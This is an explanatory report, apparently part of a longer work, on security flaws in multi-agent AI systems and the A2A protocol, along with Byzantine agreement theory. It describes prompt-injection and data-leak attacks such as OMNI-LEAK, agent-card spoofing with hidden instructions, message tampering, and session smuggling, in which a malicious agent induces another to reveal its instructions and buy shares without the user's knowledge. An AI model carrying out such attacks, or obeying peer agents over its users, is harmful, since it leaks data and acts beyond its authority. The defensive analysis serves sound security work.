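An agent can also pass on its information and permissions by creating another agent. The purchasing agent might create a temporary agent to compare flour prices and shut it down an hour later. Ordinary access control works best when administrators set up each account in advance, but here a program creates the account, often without anyone checking what the new agent receives.

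Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined this in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework. They found four kinds of flaw and built a working demonstration of each:

- A new agent could receive its parent's memory without restriction, including any malicious instruction in it.
- It could use tools and services that its task did not require.
- Its copy of the memory could go out of date when the parent's memory changed.
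- It could shut down a sibling, an agent created by the same parent.

The demonstrations also worked with models from five other companies, which suggests that the flaws are in the framework. The demonstrations show that such failures are possible, but they don't measure how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

The out-of-date copy may be the hardest of these to notice. If the restaurant group corrects false bank details for the mill in its notes, an agent created earlier that day may still hold the old details and pay the wrong account.

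Cai and colleagues also state the rules that a sound framework should follow. Let *m*(*a*) be the memory available to a parent *a*, and *m*(*b*) the memory available to its child *b*. The parent can pass on everything, a selection σ(*a*, *b*) from its own memory, or nothing. The three cases require

*m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*), *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*) and *m*(*b*) = ∅

respectively, where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". A second rule limits the child's access to tools and services. If ρ(*b*) is the child's role and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of resources authorised for that role, then

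Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)).

These rules would expose many careless designs, but a system can obey them and still pass on an attack. Under full inheritance, a malicious note in the parent's memory reaches the child without breaking the first rule. Cai and colleagues propose to give each child only the memory that its role needs, but a payment role would seem to need a note about the mill's bank details, even if the note is false. The second rule compares the child's access with its role, not with the parent's own access. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot read payroll records but can create an accounting agent that can. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent might then get the records through the accounting agent, which would stay within its role. To close this gap, a framework would also have to limit which roles each parent can assign.

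### Private data in internal messages

A relayed request can also extract information from a system. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built an orchestrator that directed two agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent emails. The database had a public table of employee information and a private table with Social Security numbers. When an ordinary user asked a question, the database agent could not read the private table or even learn that it existed, so an attacker without special access could not get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request.

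The researchers therefore had the attacker plant text in the public table. Later, a user who did have access to the private data asked a harmless question, such as which department someone worked in. The database agent came across the planted text while looking for the answer, fetched the private numbers and returned them with a request to send them on. The orchestrator then had the email agent send them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed. It checked that the user was entitled to see the numbers, but not whose text had prompted the query.

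Naik and colleagues tested five models from three companies with ten planted texts, each in two versions, one that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They ran each version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack, and some attacks worked without knowledge of the layout.

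Whether "at least one" attack succeeds is a weak measure of how often a company would lose data. Claude Sonnet 4's result also covers only ten fixed texts, and the database tables had at most 100 rows each. A single agent with access to both the database and email might leak data in the same way, so the experiment is better evidence about how permissions combine than about the number of agents. In the orchestrator design, the orchestrator had information about all the agents below it and connected the one that could read the numbers to the one that could send them out. This happened even though the lower agents had no information about one another, which should have limited the damage from any one of them.

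The National Cyber Security Centre's rule on privileges would have stopped this attack, because the database agent would have lost access to the private table after reading text that outsiders could edit. But the agent would then have been unable to answer legitimate questions that needed both tables.

Information can also leak inside a system even if the final answer contains nothing private. Yang and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a benchmark that measures how much private information passes through the internal channels that agents use to coordinate. A purchasing agent might tell the mill's agent the restaurant group's highest acceptable price to speed up the haggling. That price would not appear in the finished order, so checking only the order would miss the leak. Messages that are harmless on their own can also reveal private information when combined. The mill knows how much flour the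 group buys and the haulier knows which branches receive it, so together they could estimate how busy each branch is.

### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

An agent that lacks a permission can stop and ask for it, which is safer than relying on whatever other authority it can use. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a task state for this. The agent doing the work marks the task as needing authorisation and normally has to explain what it needs. The agent that requested the work can supply the authorisation, negotiate, refuse, or turn to a person or another service. If it is working for someone else, it can pause its own task in the same way.

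In the purchasing example, the shipping agent might need approval for an express van. It pauses the task it is doing for the mill's agent, which pauses its own task for the purchasing agent, which asks the manager, who has the authority to decide. AGNTCY says this paused state was added in version 1.0, but MuleSoft's documentation shows it in an older message format, so it probably existed earlier.

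In the specification, a credential is whatever represents the approval, such as an access token. By default, the agent that needs the credential must arrange to receive it through a channel separate from the A2A conversation, so that the credential doesn't pass through every agent in the chain. The agent may then resume work without waiting for another message, so the purchasing agent might not detect the restart unless it subscribes to updates or keeps checking the task's status.

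Agents can also agree to send credentials inside their messages, as MuleSoft's example does with an access token. The specification warns that this can expose the token to every agent that relays the message. It recommends tying the credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting sensitive contents so that only that agent can read them.

These rules cover how to ask for permission and how to deliver it, but the specification sets no standard for what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It leaves authorisation to each implementation, which may consider the skill requested, the action attempted, rules about data and the scopes of a login token. A working draft from August 2026, which AGNTCY quotes, states that A2A "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the decision or credential.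 The draft also forbids agents to treat the pause as permission for any operation. They may not assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension provides for it.

AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in publicising this gap, though the gap is plain from the specification. There is also a reasonable case for leaving it open, because a bank, a hospital and a bakery need different rules and a single set might suit none of them. Firms can add their own rules, including credentials that cryptographically limit a permission to one task. But if the mill, the haulier and the restaurant group each choose different rules, one firm may take the manager's "yes" as approval for one van, and another may take it as approval for express delivery for the rest of the month.

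Even a precise permission depends on the manager understanding the request. The manager reads an explanation written by an agent, perhaps reworded by two others, and it may rest on the same false notice that prompted the request. AGNTCY suggests showing the person both the original objective and the exact action now requested. This would help the manager notice that a flour order has led to a payment into an unfamiliar account. The payment agent still could not check the objective, because it is free text, so the enforceable part of the approval has to name the action, the resource and the task.

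Withdrawing an approval is harder still. If the manager approves the release charge on Tuesday and learns on Wednesday that the notice was false, the restaurant group can cancel the credential, provided its issuer supports cancellation. But the haulier's agent may already have created another agent with a copy of the credential, or saved a plan that treats the charge as approved, and A2A has no standard way to find and cancel these.

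## Impersonation, altered messages and misused sessions

In the freight-charge example, every agent was genuine and every message arrived as its sender wrote it. Two other kinds of attack each break one of those conditions. A stranger might set up an agent that poses as the mill's and collect the restaurant group's money, or someone who controls the service that relays messages between the firms might change the account number in the mill's real invoice. In a third kind, both conditions hold, but the haulier's real agent might start asking for unrelated information halfway through a conversation about a delivery.

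Each attack calls for a different check. To detect the false mill, the purchasing agent has to verify who it is dealing with, and to detect the altered invoice, it has to verify that the text is what the mill sent. Neither check would catch the haulier's agent, so the restaurant group would have to judge whether its questions are relevant to the job.

### What an agent card proves

An agent's owner writes its card. If the purchasing agent fetches the card over a secure connection from the mill's domain, it has good evidence that whoever controls the domain published the card, but none that the contents are true. Anyone can register a similar-looking domain and publish a well-formed card there. Ghumare describes a version of this called shadowing, in which a false card is identical to a trusted one except for the address for requests.

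Skills are even easier to fake. On an A2A card, a skill is a name, a description and some tags, all supplied by the owner. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol offers no way to verify skills. A rogue agent could advertise tax expertise, receive a client's confidential accounts and return an invented answer. This would break no protocol rule, and the client would see a completed task.

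The card is also text that a language model reads before choosing a partner. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten ways to exploit this. Some steer the choice of agent, for example with hidden instructions or unsupported claims about accuracy. Others misdescribe the agent, for example by listing skills that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The rest hide the manipulation from automated checks with unusual characters, padding or missing fields.

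To see what real cards contain, the researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people read them all and disagreed on ten, each time over whether the card was benign or suspicious. After settling these disagreements, they labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card, for a cryptocurrency agent, contained a sentence amid ordinary advertising copy telling other agents to recommend it first. Such cases show that advertising can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. The labels cover only the cards' text, so an agent with a benign card may still behave badly.

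### What a signature adds

A signed card carries a cryptographic signature over its contents. The provider first puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the signature, and then signs it with a private key. The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address or a skill since the card was signed, the check fails. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the signature field in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check the signature.

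Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) and the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* both describe signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". This is an overstatement, because the signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed the card, but not that the key belongs to the mill. The signature can include a web address where the client may fetch the public key, and an impostor can use that address to supply his own key. The specification also allows clients to keep a list of keys they already trust, which works well for regular suppliers once somebody has established which key is the mill's. Ghumare is more careful and writes that signing fixes the card's integrity but not identity.

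A signature also doesn't make the card's claims true. The mill might exaggerate its skills on a properly signed card, or its agent might turn hostile months after the restaurant group approved it.

A provider can choose whether to sign its card. A client should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but in technical standards "should" permits exceptions. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes signing and verifying as separate features, both of which developers must switch on. A provider can therefore sign cards that no client checks. If a client also accepts unsigned cards, an impostor can leave the signature out.

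Making signatures compulsory would not close every gap. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that all parties follow every requirement and recommendation in the specification and turn on every optional safeguard, including signing. They used language models to convert the text of version 1.0 into a formal map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harmful sequences that the rules still allow. Automated checks accepted 16 candidates, and the researchers kept 11 after manually rejecting four false alarms and one duplicate. Two of the 11 concern discovery: the unverified skills and which signing keys to trust. Developers can add checks that the specification omits, so some products may not have these gaps.

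A client can also screen a card before its orchestrator reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested separate language models, with no tools or memory, as judges. When the researchers inserted attacks into real cards, the best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the 310 cards from the internet, it caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so over a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the benign cards. Detection rates also varied widely by model on a set of artificial hostile cards, from 26 to 92% across nine judges. The study did not test whether the cards would have fooled a working orchestrator, or how well the judges would detect attacks adapted to evade them.

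### Altered messages between honest agents

An attacker who can change messages does not need a false identity. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an *Agent-in-the-Middle* attack, in which the attacker intercepts and rewrites the messages between one victim agent and the others. This does not require changing any agent's model or instructions. For simplicity, the researchers model a system as agents and the directed messages between them, leaving out tools and databases.

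An attacker who controls every message reaching the purchasing agent is in one respect stronger than a hostile member of the group. A dishonest haulier can lie only in its own name, but this attacker can send matching false reports in the names of the mill, the haulier and the payments company. The purchasing agent then cannot detect the lie by comparing its sources, because they all agree.

An attacker may only want to stop the work. *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a study of defences, adapted the attack to try to make the whole system refuse its task, and measured the share of queries the system refused. In the purchasing example, the agents would decline an ordinary flour order. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) extends the idea by training a model to plan inconspicuous alterations over several rounds of conversation. Both the original attack and this extension work because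 channels between agents often lack proper checks on who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it.

How realistic this threat is depends on where the agents run. Agents inside a single program usually pass messages by ordinary function calls, and an attacker who can rewrite those messages probably controls the program already and could do worse. Between firms, encryption protects messages from someone who only taps the network. A more plausible attacker controls a relay, gateway or message queue that decrypts each message and sends it on over a new connection. Yang and colleagues classify this position as A4.

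The usual remedy is for the sender to sign each message with a key that the relay does not have. The signature must also cover the message's place in the conversation, or the relay could hold back a genuine message and deliver it later, when it means something else. Lotfi and colleagues also list a gap in the protection of artifacts that arrive in pieces. Signatures are less useful where an intermediary is supposed to rewrite what it receives. An orchestrator that condenses three supplier reports into one paragraph produces new text that none of the suppliers' signatures covers.

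### Abuse of a genuine conversation

In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls *agent session smuggling*. A client agent sends a normal request to a malicious remote agent. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra questions or instructions, which the client agent handles as part of the task. The remote agent then returns the answer the client wanted, and the user sees nothing unusual.

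The attack depends on the session being *stateful*, which means that both agents remember earlier turns and use them to interpret new messages. A hostile agent with its own model can begin with harmless questions, adjust to the replies and build up trust, whereas a hostile web page has one chance to deceive its reader and cannot react to the result. Unit 42 contrasts such agents with MCP servers, which usually handle each request in isolation and do not run on a model.

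The team built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant acted for a user and delegated research to a malicious assistant. In one, the user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant responded to the news request with a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions. Between the request and the final summary, the financial assistant's log contains 17 entries that the user never asked for. The financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its tools and the whole conversation, including the portfolio.

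In the other demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had, perhaps from an earlier leak. The extra steps showed up in the developers' interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't give a success rate, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. The share purchase also required a financial assistant that could trade without asking anyone. Unit 42's main recommendation is that a person should confirm such actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. It also suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the session if they diverge. This check would catch a share purchase during a news search,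 but it would be less reliable for the purchasing agent, because a mill has good reasons to ask about delivery addresses, opening hours and sometimes budgets.

Unit 42 says its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself, and attributes the problem to the trust that agents place in their peers. This seems right for the attack it demonstrated. Any protocol for long tasks has to let the remote agent ask questions, and A2A carries them as free text, so the protocol cannot filter out prying ones. Signed cards would not have helped, because the malicious agent did not lie about its identity. Unit 42 recommends them against impersonation, but acknowledges that they cannot stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

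Lotfi and colleagues found a weakness in the A2A specification itself. A task belongs to the client that created it, but a context, the shared history that links several tasks, has no owner. Suppose a rival restaurant also buys from the mill and learns the identifier of the purchasing agent's context. The rival can log in under its own name and open a new task in that context. The mill's agent may then answer using the restaurant group's history, including its prices and earlier approvals. The rival's messages also stay in the history and can distort later answers to the restaurant group.

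The rival must first learn the identifier, so long random identifiers reduce the risk. But identifiers end up in logs and pass through other systems, and they are a poor substitute for checking who is asking. Lotfi and colleagues built a formal model of the rules, and a computer search of the model found the attack. The attack disappeared when they added an ownership check. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on a fix.

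### What TLS and OAuth leave unproved

A2A relies on ordinary web security standards. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, encrypts a connection and ties the server's key to a domain name. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *InterSAGE* that the recipient cannot learn from any of this who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. If an intruder replaces the mill's agent on the mill's own server, the connection will look the same.

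OAuth addresses a different problem. It lets a person give one application access to an account held elsewhere, for example by letting a printing service read their online photographs without sharing a password. It assumes that a person approves the application's request for data held on a server. When the mill's agent contacts the haulier's, both are programs that need to check each other, and there may be nobody present to approve the request. OAuth has a mode for programs that act on their own, but it identifies only the client application. A proposed extension of a related login standard adds fields for an agent's identity and for the chain of delegation behind a request. Zou and colleagues object that it still omits the agent's developer, code, operator and circumstances of deployment, all of which they want an agent to prove.

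They are promoting their own protocol suite, so they have reason to stress the shortcomings of existing standards. But Lotfi and colleagues found a related problem in A2A. Each agent authenticates only its immediate caller, so if the restaurant group's order leads the mill to book a van, the haulier's agent knows that the mill is asking but has no verified information about the restaurant group. When the haulier's agent then asks for a credential, the request travels back up the chain and appears to the manager to come from the group's own purchasing agent, so the manager cannot reliably tell which agent wants the credential.

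This also weakens the specification's advice to tie a credential to the agent that requested it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this is hard to do across several hops because the protocol never identifies the agent that made the original request. They propose a signed record of the originator and the chain. Another proposal for linking agents across firms is to use decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove control of its identity without a single issuing authority.

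Better proof of identity would not ensure that an agent's messages are true. An agent could prove its developer, code, operator and deployment and still repeat a false notice it had read on a freight website.

### Attacks at each stage of the protocol

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured six attacks that together cover an A2A exchange from discovery to the final artifact. They adapted the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent directs three remote agents, to travel, healthcare and finance. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The benchmark has 1,800 tasks. Each field has 100 harmless tasks and 100 for each attack except capability cloaking, which the researchers tested by running the harmless tasks with one dishonest agent in the group. They also repeated four of the attacks with NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA filter. The ranges in the table show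 how results varied across the three fields.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Success | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-card spoofing | Discovery | Places near-copies of a genuine card among the choices | 82–83% | not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Discovery | Runs an agent that behaves differently from its card | 100% | not tested |
| Cycle overflow | Initiation and processing | Makes agents refine each other's results without end | 100% | 66–73% |
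| Half-open task flooding | Initiation and interaction | Opens many tasks that wait for an answer that never comes | 100% | 85–91% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Processing | Points an agent to a file inside its own private network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Completion | Returns a document with active code in it | 100% | 91–94% |

The spoofing result is less alarming than it looks, because a model choosing at random would fail about as often. Each model had to pick the one genuine card from a set with up to ten altered copies, and picking a copy counted as a successful attack. With *k* copies, random choice fails with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is about 90% for a set of this size. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, did slightly better than chance on average. In a separate test, the failure rate rose from 76% with three copies to 87% with five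 and 95% with seven. Random choice would give 75%, 83% and 88%, so most of the rise comes from the growing number of wrong options.

Many of the copies differed from the original only in a detail such as a version number, and a model cannot determine which version came first without a trusted signature or other outside reference. Only one of the nine kinds of alteration changed the address to which the client would send its request. If a model selected a copy with any other alteration, it would have failed the test, but the request might still have reached the genuine agent. The experiment therefore gives good reason to use verifiable cards, but it is a poor estimate of how often an impostor would receive an order. It also assumes that an attacker can fill a catalogue with false entries, a form of Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

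Some of the 100% figures also need qualification. Li and colleagues counted a script injection as successful when the document containing a test marker reached the client agent, whether or not a browser would have run the code. They counted cloaking as successful when the system failed to notice the dishonest agent. That agent had instructions to return obviously invented data under a banner saying it was invented, which makes the failure more striking, but the test did not measure whether the system would notice subtle deception. The score on harmless tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance. The sample system exists to demonstrate the protocol, so a commercial deployment may well have protections that it lacks.

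The filter sat between the user and the system, so it could not inspect messages among the agents. It worked best against request forgery, probably because a suspicious file address is visible in the user's request. A flood of half-finished tasks can consist of requests that each look normal, so a filter that judges them one by one has little to detect.

Three of the attacks also succeeded every time in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and all six succeeded in 98 to 100% of trials on a rival protocol called ANP. Several are old web attacks that engineers know how to limit. A server can cap the number of unfinished tasks per client, stop loops after a fixed number of rounds, refuse to contact addresses inside its own network and strip active code from documents. Capability cloaking has no routine remedy, because the client cannot see inside the remote agent and has to judge it by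 its results.

The trials were also fairly short. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) classes A2ASecBench among benchmarks with a limited number of steps, and introduces a new benchmark that follows an attack through long tasks to its final consequences. A purchasing agent that accepts a false supplier on Monday may not order from it until Friday, and by then several other agents may have used the supplier's prices in their plans.

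## Byzantine agents and the mathematics of agreement

The restaurant group could protect itself against one false report by asking several agents and acting only when they agree. A Byzantine agent can undermine this by giving each of the others a different answer. Honest agents may then count different votes and reach different decisions, even though each correctly follows the majority it saw.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when a group can reach agreement even if some of its members are unreliable. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors. The generals represent computers, such as the processors in a missile defence system that all calculate the same result and vote on it. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story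 because much of the fame of the dining philosophers problem, another computer science puzzle, came from its story.

The three authors reduced the problem to a single order. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If a group can do this, each general can take a turn as commander and announce his opinion. All loyal generals then hold the same list of opinions, so any fixed rule, such as a majority vote, gives them the same plan.

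### Three agents, one of them faulty

Suppose the mill's agent, acting as commander, tells the purchasing agent and the shipping agent whether the flour will be ready on Thursday or Friday. The two recipients then compare what they heard. One of the three agents may be faulty, and the honest ones don't know which. The messages are unsigned, so a faulty agent can claim to have heard anything.

| Faulty agent | What the purchasing agent hears | What the shipping agent hears | What the conditions require |
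|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping agent | "Thursday" from the mill, "the mill told me Friday" from the shipping agent | Does not matter | The purchasing agent uses Thursday |
| Purchasing agent | Does not matter | "Friday" from the mill, "the mill told me Thursday" from the purchasing agent | The shipping agent uses Friday |
| Mill's agent | The same as in the first row | The same as in the second row | Both use the same day |

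The purchasing agent receives the same messages in the first and third cases, so it has to use Thursday in both. The shipping agent receives the same messages in the second and third cases, so it has to use Friday in both. In the third case, where the mill's agent lies, the two honest agents therefore settle on different days. Further questions don't help as long as the faulty agent keeps to its lie.

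Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have "proved" false results, and they cite the rigorous proof they published in 1980. They also show that approximate agreement is no easier. Even if the agents only had to choose delivery times within ten minutes of each other, a group of three could not cope with one liar among them.

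### The one-third limit

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. Suppose the mill's agent also informs the payment agent, and each of the three recipients tells the other two what it heard. Each recipient now has three reports and takes the majority. If the mill's agent is honest and the shipping agent lies, the other two recipients each have two true reports and one false one. If the mill's agent is the liar, the three recipients are honest, so they all end up with the same three reports and reach the same result. If there is no majority, they use a default they chose in advance.

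In general, *n* participants can tolerate *f* faulty ones, using unsigned messages, only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

A group therefore needs at least four participants to tolerate one faulty member, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. The general limit follows from the case of a group of three. If a method let six agents tolerate two faulty ones, three computers could run two agents each. One faulty computer would corrupt only two agents, which the method tolerates, so the three computers could tolerate one faulty computer, which the table shows is impossible.

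Tolerating more faulty agents also takes more messages. With two possible liars, the agents must report what they heard and then report what the others said they had heard. In a group of seven, that last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

The method assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that recipients know who sent them, and that an agent can detect when an expected message is missing. An attacker who controls a relay between the firms breaks the first two assumptions. Lamport and colleagues point out that if messages pass through a network, the network's nodes also count among the participants that may be faulty. The basic method also needs a direct link between every pair of agents. In a star network, one faulty agent at the centre can mislead all the others.

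### What signatures change

Agreement is impossible in the three-agent case because an agent can lie about what it heard. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. If the mill's agent signs its message, the shipping agent can't claim it read "Friday" when it read "Thursday", because it can't produce the mill's signature on the false version.

If the mill's agent sends "Thursday" to one recipient and "Friday" to the other, the recipients forward the signed originals to each other. Each then has two contradictory messages signed by the mill, which proves that the mill's agent is faulty. Both apply the same rule, such as cancelling the delivery, so they still agree, and three agents can now cope with one traitor.

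The same idea works for any number of traitors. Each recipient adds its signature before passing the order on, and the relaying continues long enough that traitors can't succeed by holding back a second signed order and showing it to only one honest agent near the end. By then, the order must carry so many signatures that at least one belongs to an honest agent, which will already have shown the order to everyone. Signed messages also need sequence numbers so that a traitor can't reuse an old order.

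A guarantee that holds for "any number of traitors" ensures only that the honest agents will agree on what each member of the group announced. If four of seven agents are traitors and the group then takes a majority vote, the honest agents will all count the same votes correctly but be outvoted.

### How Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance works

The signed-message method needs time limits so that agents know when no more messages will come. Otherwise, a late order might reach some agents and not others. On the internet, an attacker can delay messages until they miss any deadline. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, usually called PBFT, that keeps honest machines in agreement however slow the network is. Without time limits, the group again needs 3*f* + 1 members, even though they can authenticate their messages.

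PBFT keeps copies of one service, called *replicas*, on several machines. Suppose the restaurant group keeps its order book on four servers, one of which may be faulty. One manager places a flour order while another cancels the latest order. If some servers process the cancellation first, their order books will differ. The servers therefore have to agree on a sequence, which they do in these steps:

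1. One replica, the *primary*, gives the request a sequence number and sends this assignment to the others.
2. Each of the others tells the whole group that it accepts the assignment, unless it has already accepted a different request for the same number. A replica is prepared once it has the primary's proposal and 2*f* matching acceptances.
3. Each prepared replica announces this to the group. When a replica has 2*f* + 1 such announcements, it carries out the request after all those with lower numbers.
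4. The client accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be honest.

Castro and Liskov explain the one-third limit in the 2002 journal version of their work, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*. In a group of *n* servers, of which up to *f* may be faulty, a server can wait for only *n* − *f* replies, since the faulty ones may never reply. Any two sets of *n* − *f* servers have at least *n* − 2*f* in common. But the servers that did not reply may just be slow, so *f* of the shared servers may be faulty. The shared servers are therefore certain to include an honest one only if *n* − 3*f* is at least 1. With four servers, one of which may be faulty, any two sets of three share at least two servers. At least one of those is honest, and an honest server will not accept two different requests for the same place in the sequence.

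If the primary stops working, timers on the other replicas expire and the next replica in the rotation takes over. The new primary collects evidence of what the group had accepted, so a request that any honest replica has already carried out keeps its number. Faulty replicas can be primary at most *f* times in a row. In the 1999 tests, a file system built on PBFT ran 3% slower than a standard one without replication.

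The proofs depend on assumptions that are easier to meet in a computer room than in a market of agents. Agreement holds however long messages take, but progress depends on timing, since the group may give no answer while an attacker is delaying its messages. The proofs also assume a known list of members, of whom at most *f* are faulty. The 2002 version of PBFT restores replicas periodically, so that this limit applies to a short window instead of the system's whole lifetime. An open market has no fixed membership, so nobody could say how large *f* is. The members must also know one another's keys, and PBFT does not establish which key belongs to which member.

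Two further assumptions are that replicas are deterministic, so the same request in the same state always gives the same result, and that they fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each machine, and warn that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. A later extension, *BASE*, lets each replica run a different implementation of the service, so that one bug is less likely to make them all fail.

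### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even if all these assumptions hold, the protocols do not establish that the agreed value is true. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They observed that a few traitors can tip a majority vote between attack and retreat only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". This reasoning fails for questions of fact. If the honest agents are evenly split over whether a bank account belongs to the mill, acting on the wrong answer would still lose the money.

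Later work usually requires that honest participants agree, that they eventually decide, and that if they all start with the same value, they end with it. The last requirement, called *validity*, doesn't restrict the result when honest participants start with different values. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a method for agreeing on a number one binary digit at a time, and notes that the result may be a value no honest participant proposed. Suppose three honest agents propose ordering 3, 5 and 6 pallets, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Each digit is 1 in two of the three proposals, so the group can end up ordering 111, or 7 pallets.

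A stricter definition, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) calls strong validity, requires the final value to come from at least one honest participant. That would rule out the 7 pallets, but not a payment to an account number that an honest agent had copied from a false notice.

The same gap exists for commands. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a properly authorised command to delete the only usable backup. PBFT and similar protocols, working as designed, can make every honest replica carry it out. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a faulty client can also write garbage to a shared file. They rely on access control to contain the damage, but this doesn't help if the client is a confused deputy.

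PBFT replicas can check some proposed values. If an operation needs the current time, the primary proposes it, and the replicas need a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting it, such as comparing it with their own clocks. No comparable rule exists for questions such as whether a supplier is reliable. Each agent can form an opinion, but the protocol can only determine which opinion the group records.

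### Why language models fit these protocols badly

Classical protocols compare values exactly, but language models rarely word the same answer identically. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest agents given the same evidence can write different texts that mean the same thing, while a Byzantine agent can write an equally fluent text that means something else. The simplest remedy is to have agents vote on a fixed label such as "approve" or "reject". The record then omits their reasons, so two groups that approved an order on incompatible grounds would leave identical records.

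Xu and colleagues tried to certify the meaning as well, and found a flaw in their own protocol. In a group of ten agents, the eight honest ones split five to three between two verdicts. The two Byzantine agents joined the three, which produced a tie, and the published tie-break rule favoured their verdict. The protocol issued a valid certificate for it, even though most honest agents had rejected it. They fixed this in four lines of code, but every stated theorem about the protocol had been true even with the flaw.

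Once PBFT has committed a request, the decision is permanent, but language-model agents may abandon a majority view after reading each other's reasoning. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give an example in which three agents answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. After the exchange, one of the two agents that answered 17 sees its mistake, and the majority shifts to the correct answer, 13. Their protocol waits for the group's answer to become stable, but it assumes that a failed agent only stops responding. A Byzantine agent could instead argue the group out of a correct answer.

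Honest agents can also drift into agreement on a false claim. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) considers a group in which each exchange slightly raises the average belief in a claim, whatever the evidence. If each exchange adds 0.01, the average rises from 0.3 to 1, or certainty, in 70 exchanges. In simulations based on small models, several populations confidently agreed on false claims in this way.

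Some of these problems disappear if ordinary software runs the protocol and the model only supplies a proposal in a fixed format. The one-third limit then applies as usual. Letting the models run the protocol themselves is riskier. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found that prompted agents can fail to agree even where theory guarantees that a method exists. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found agreement unreliable even with no Byzantine agent present.

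*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often tolerate a larger share of faulty agents than the one-third limit allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns guaranteed agreement against the worst possible liar. The paper measured how often the groups answered correctly on tasks such as school mathematics, where an agent can check an answer for itself.

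### Seven agents and a majority vote

Whether a group reaches the right answer depends on how accurate its members are and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose seven agents vote on whether a payment request is genuine, with four votes making a majority. Each honest agent is right with probability 0.9, all Byzantine agents back the same wrong answer, and everyone sees the same seven votes. With unsigned messages, that last condition is guaranteed only if at most two agents are Byzantine. If three are, it depends on signatures and time limits, or on an honest vote counter.

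If the honest agents err independently, the chance of a correct majority is as follows.

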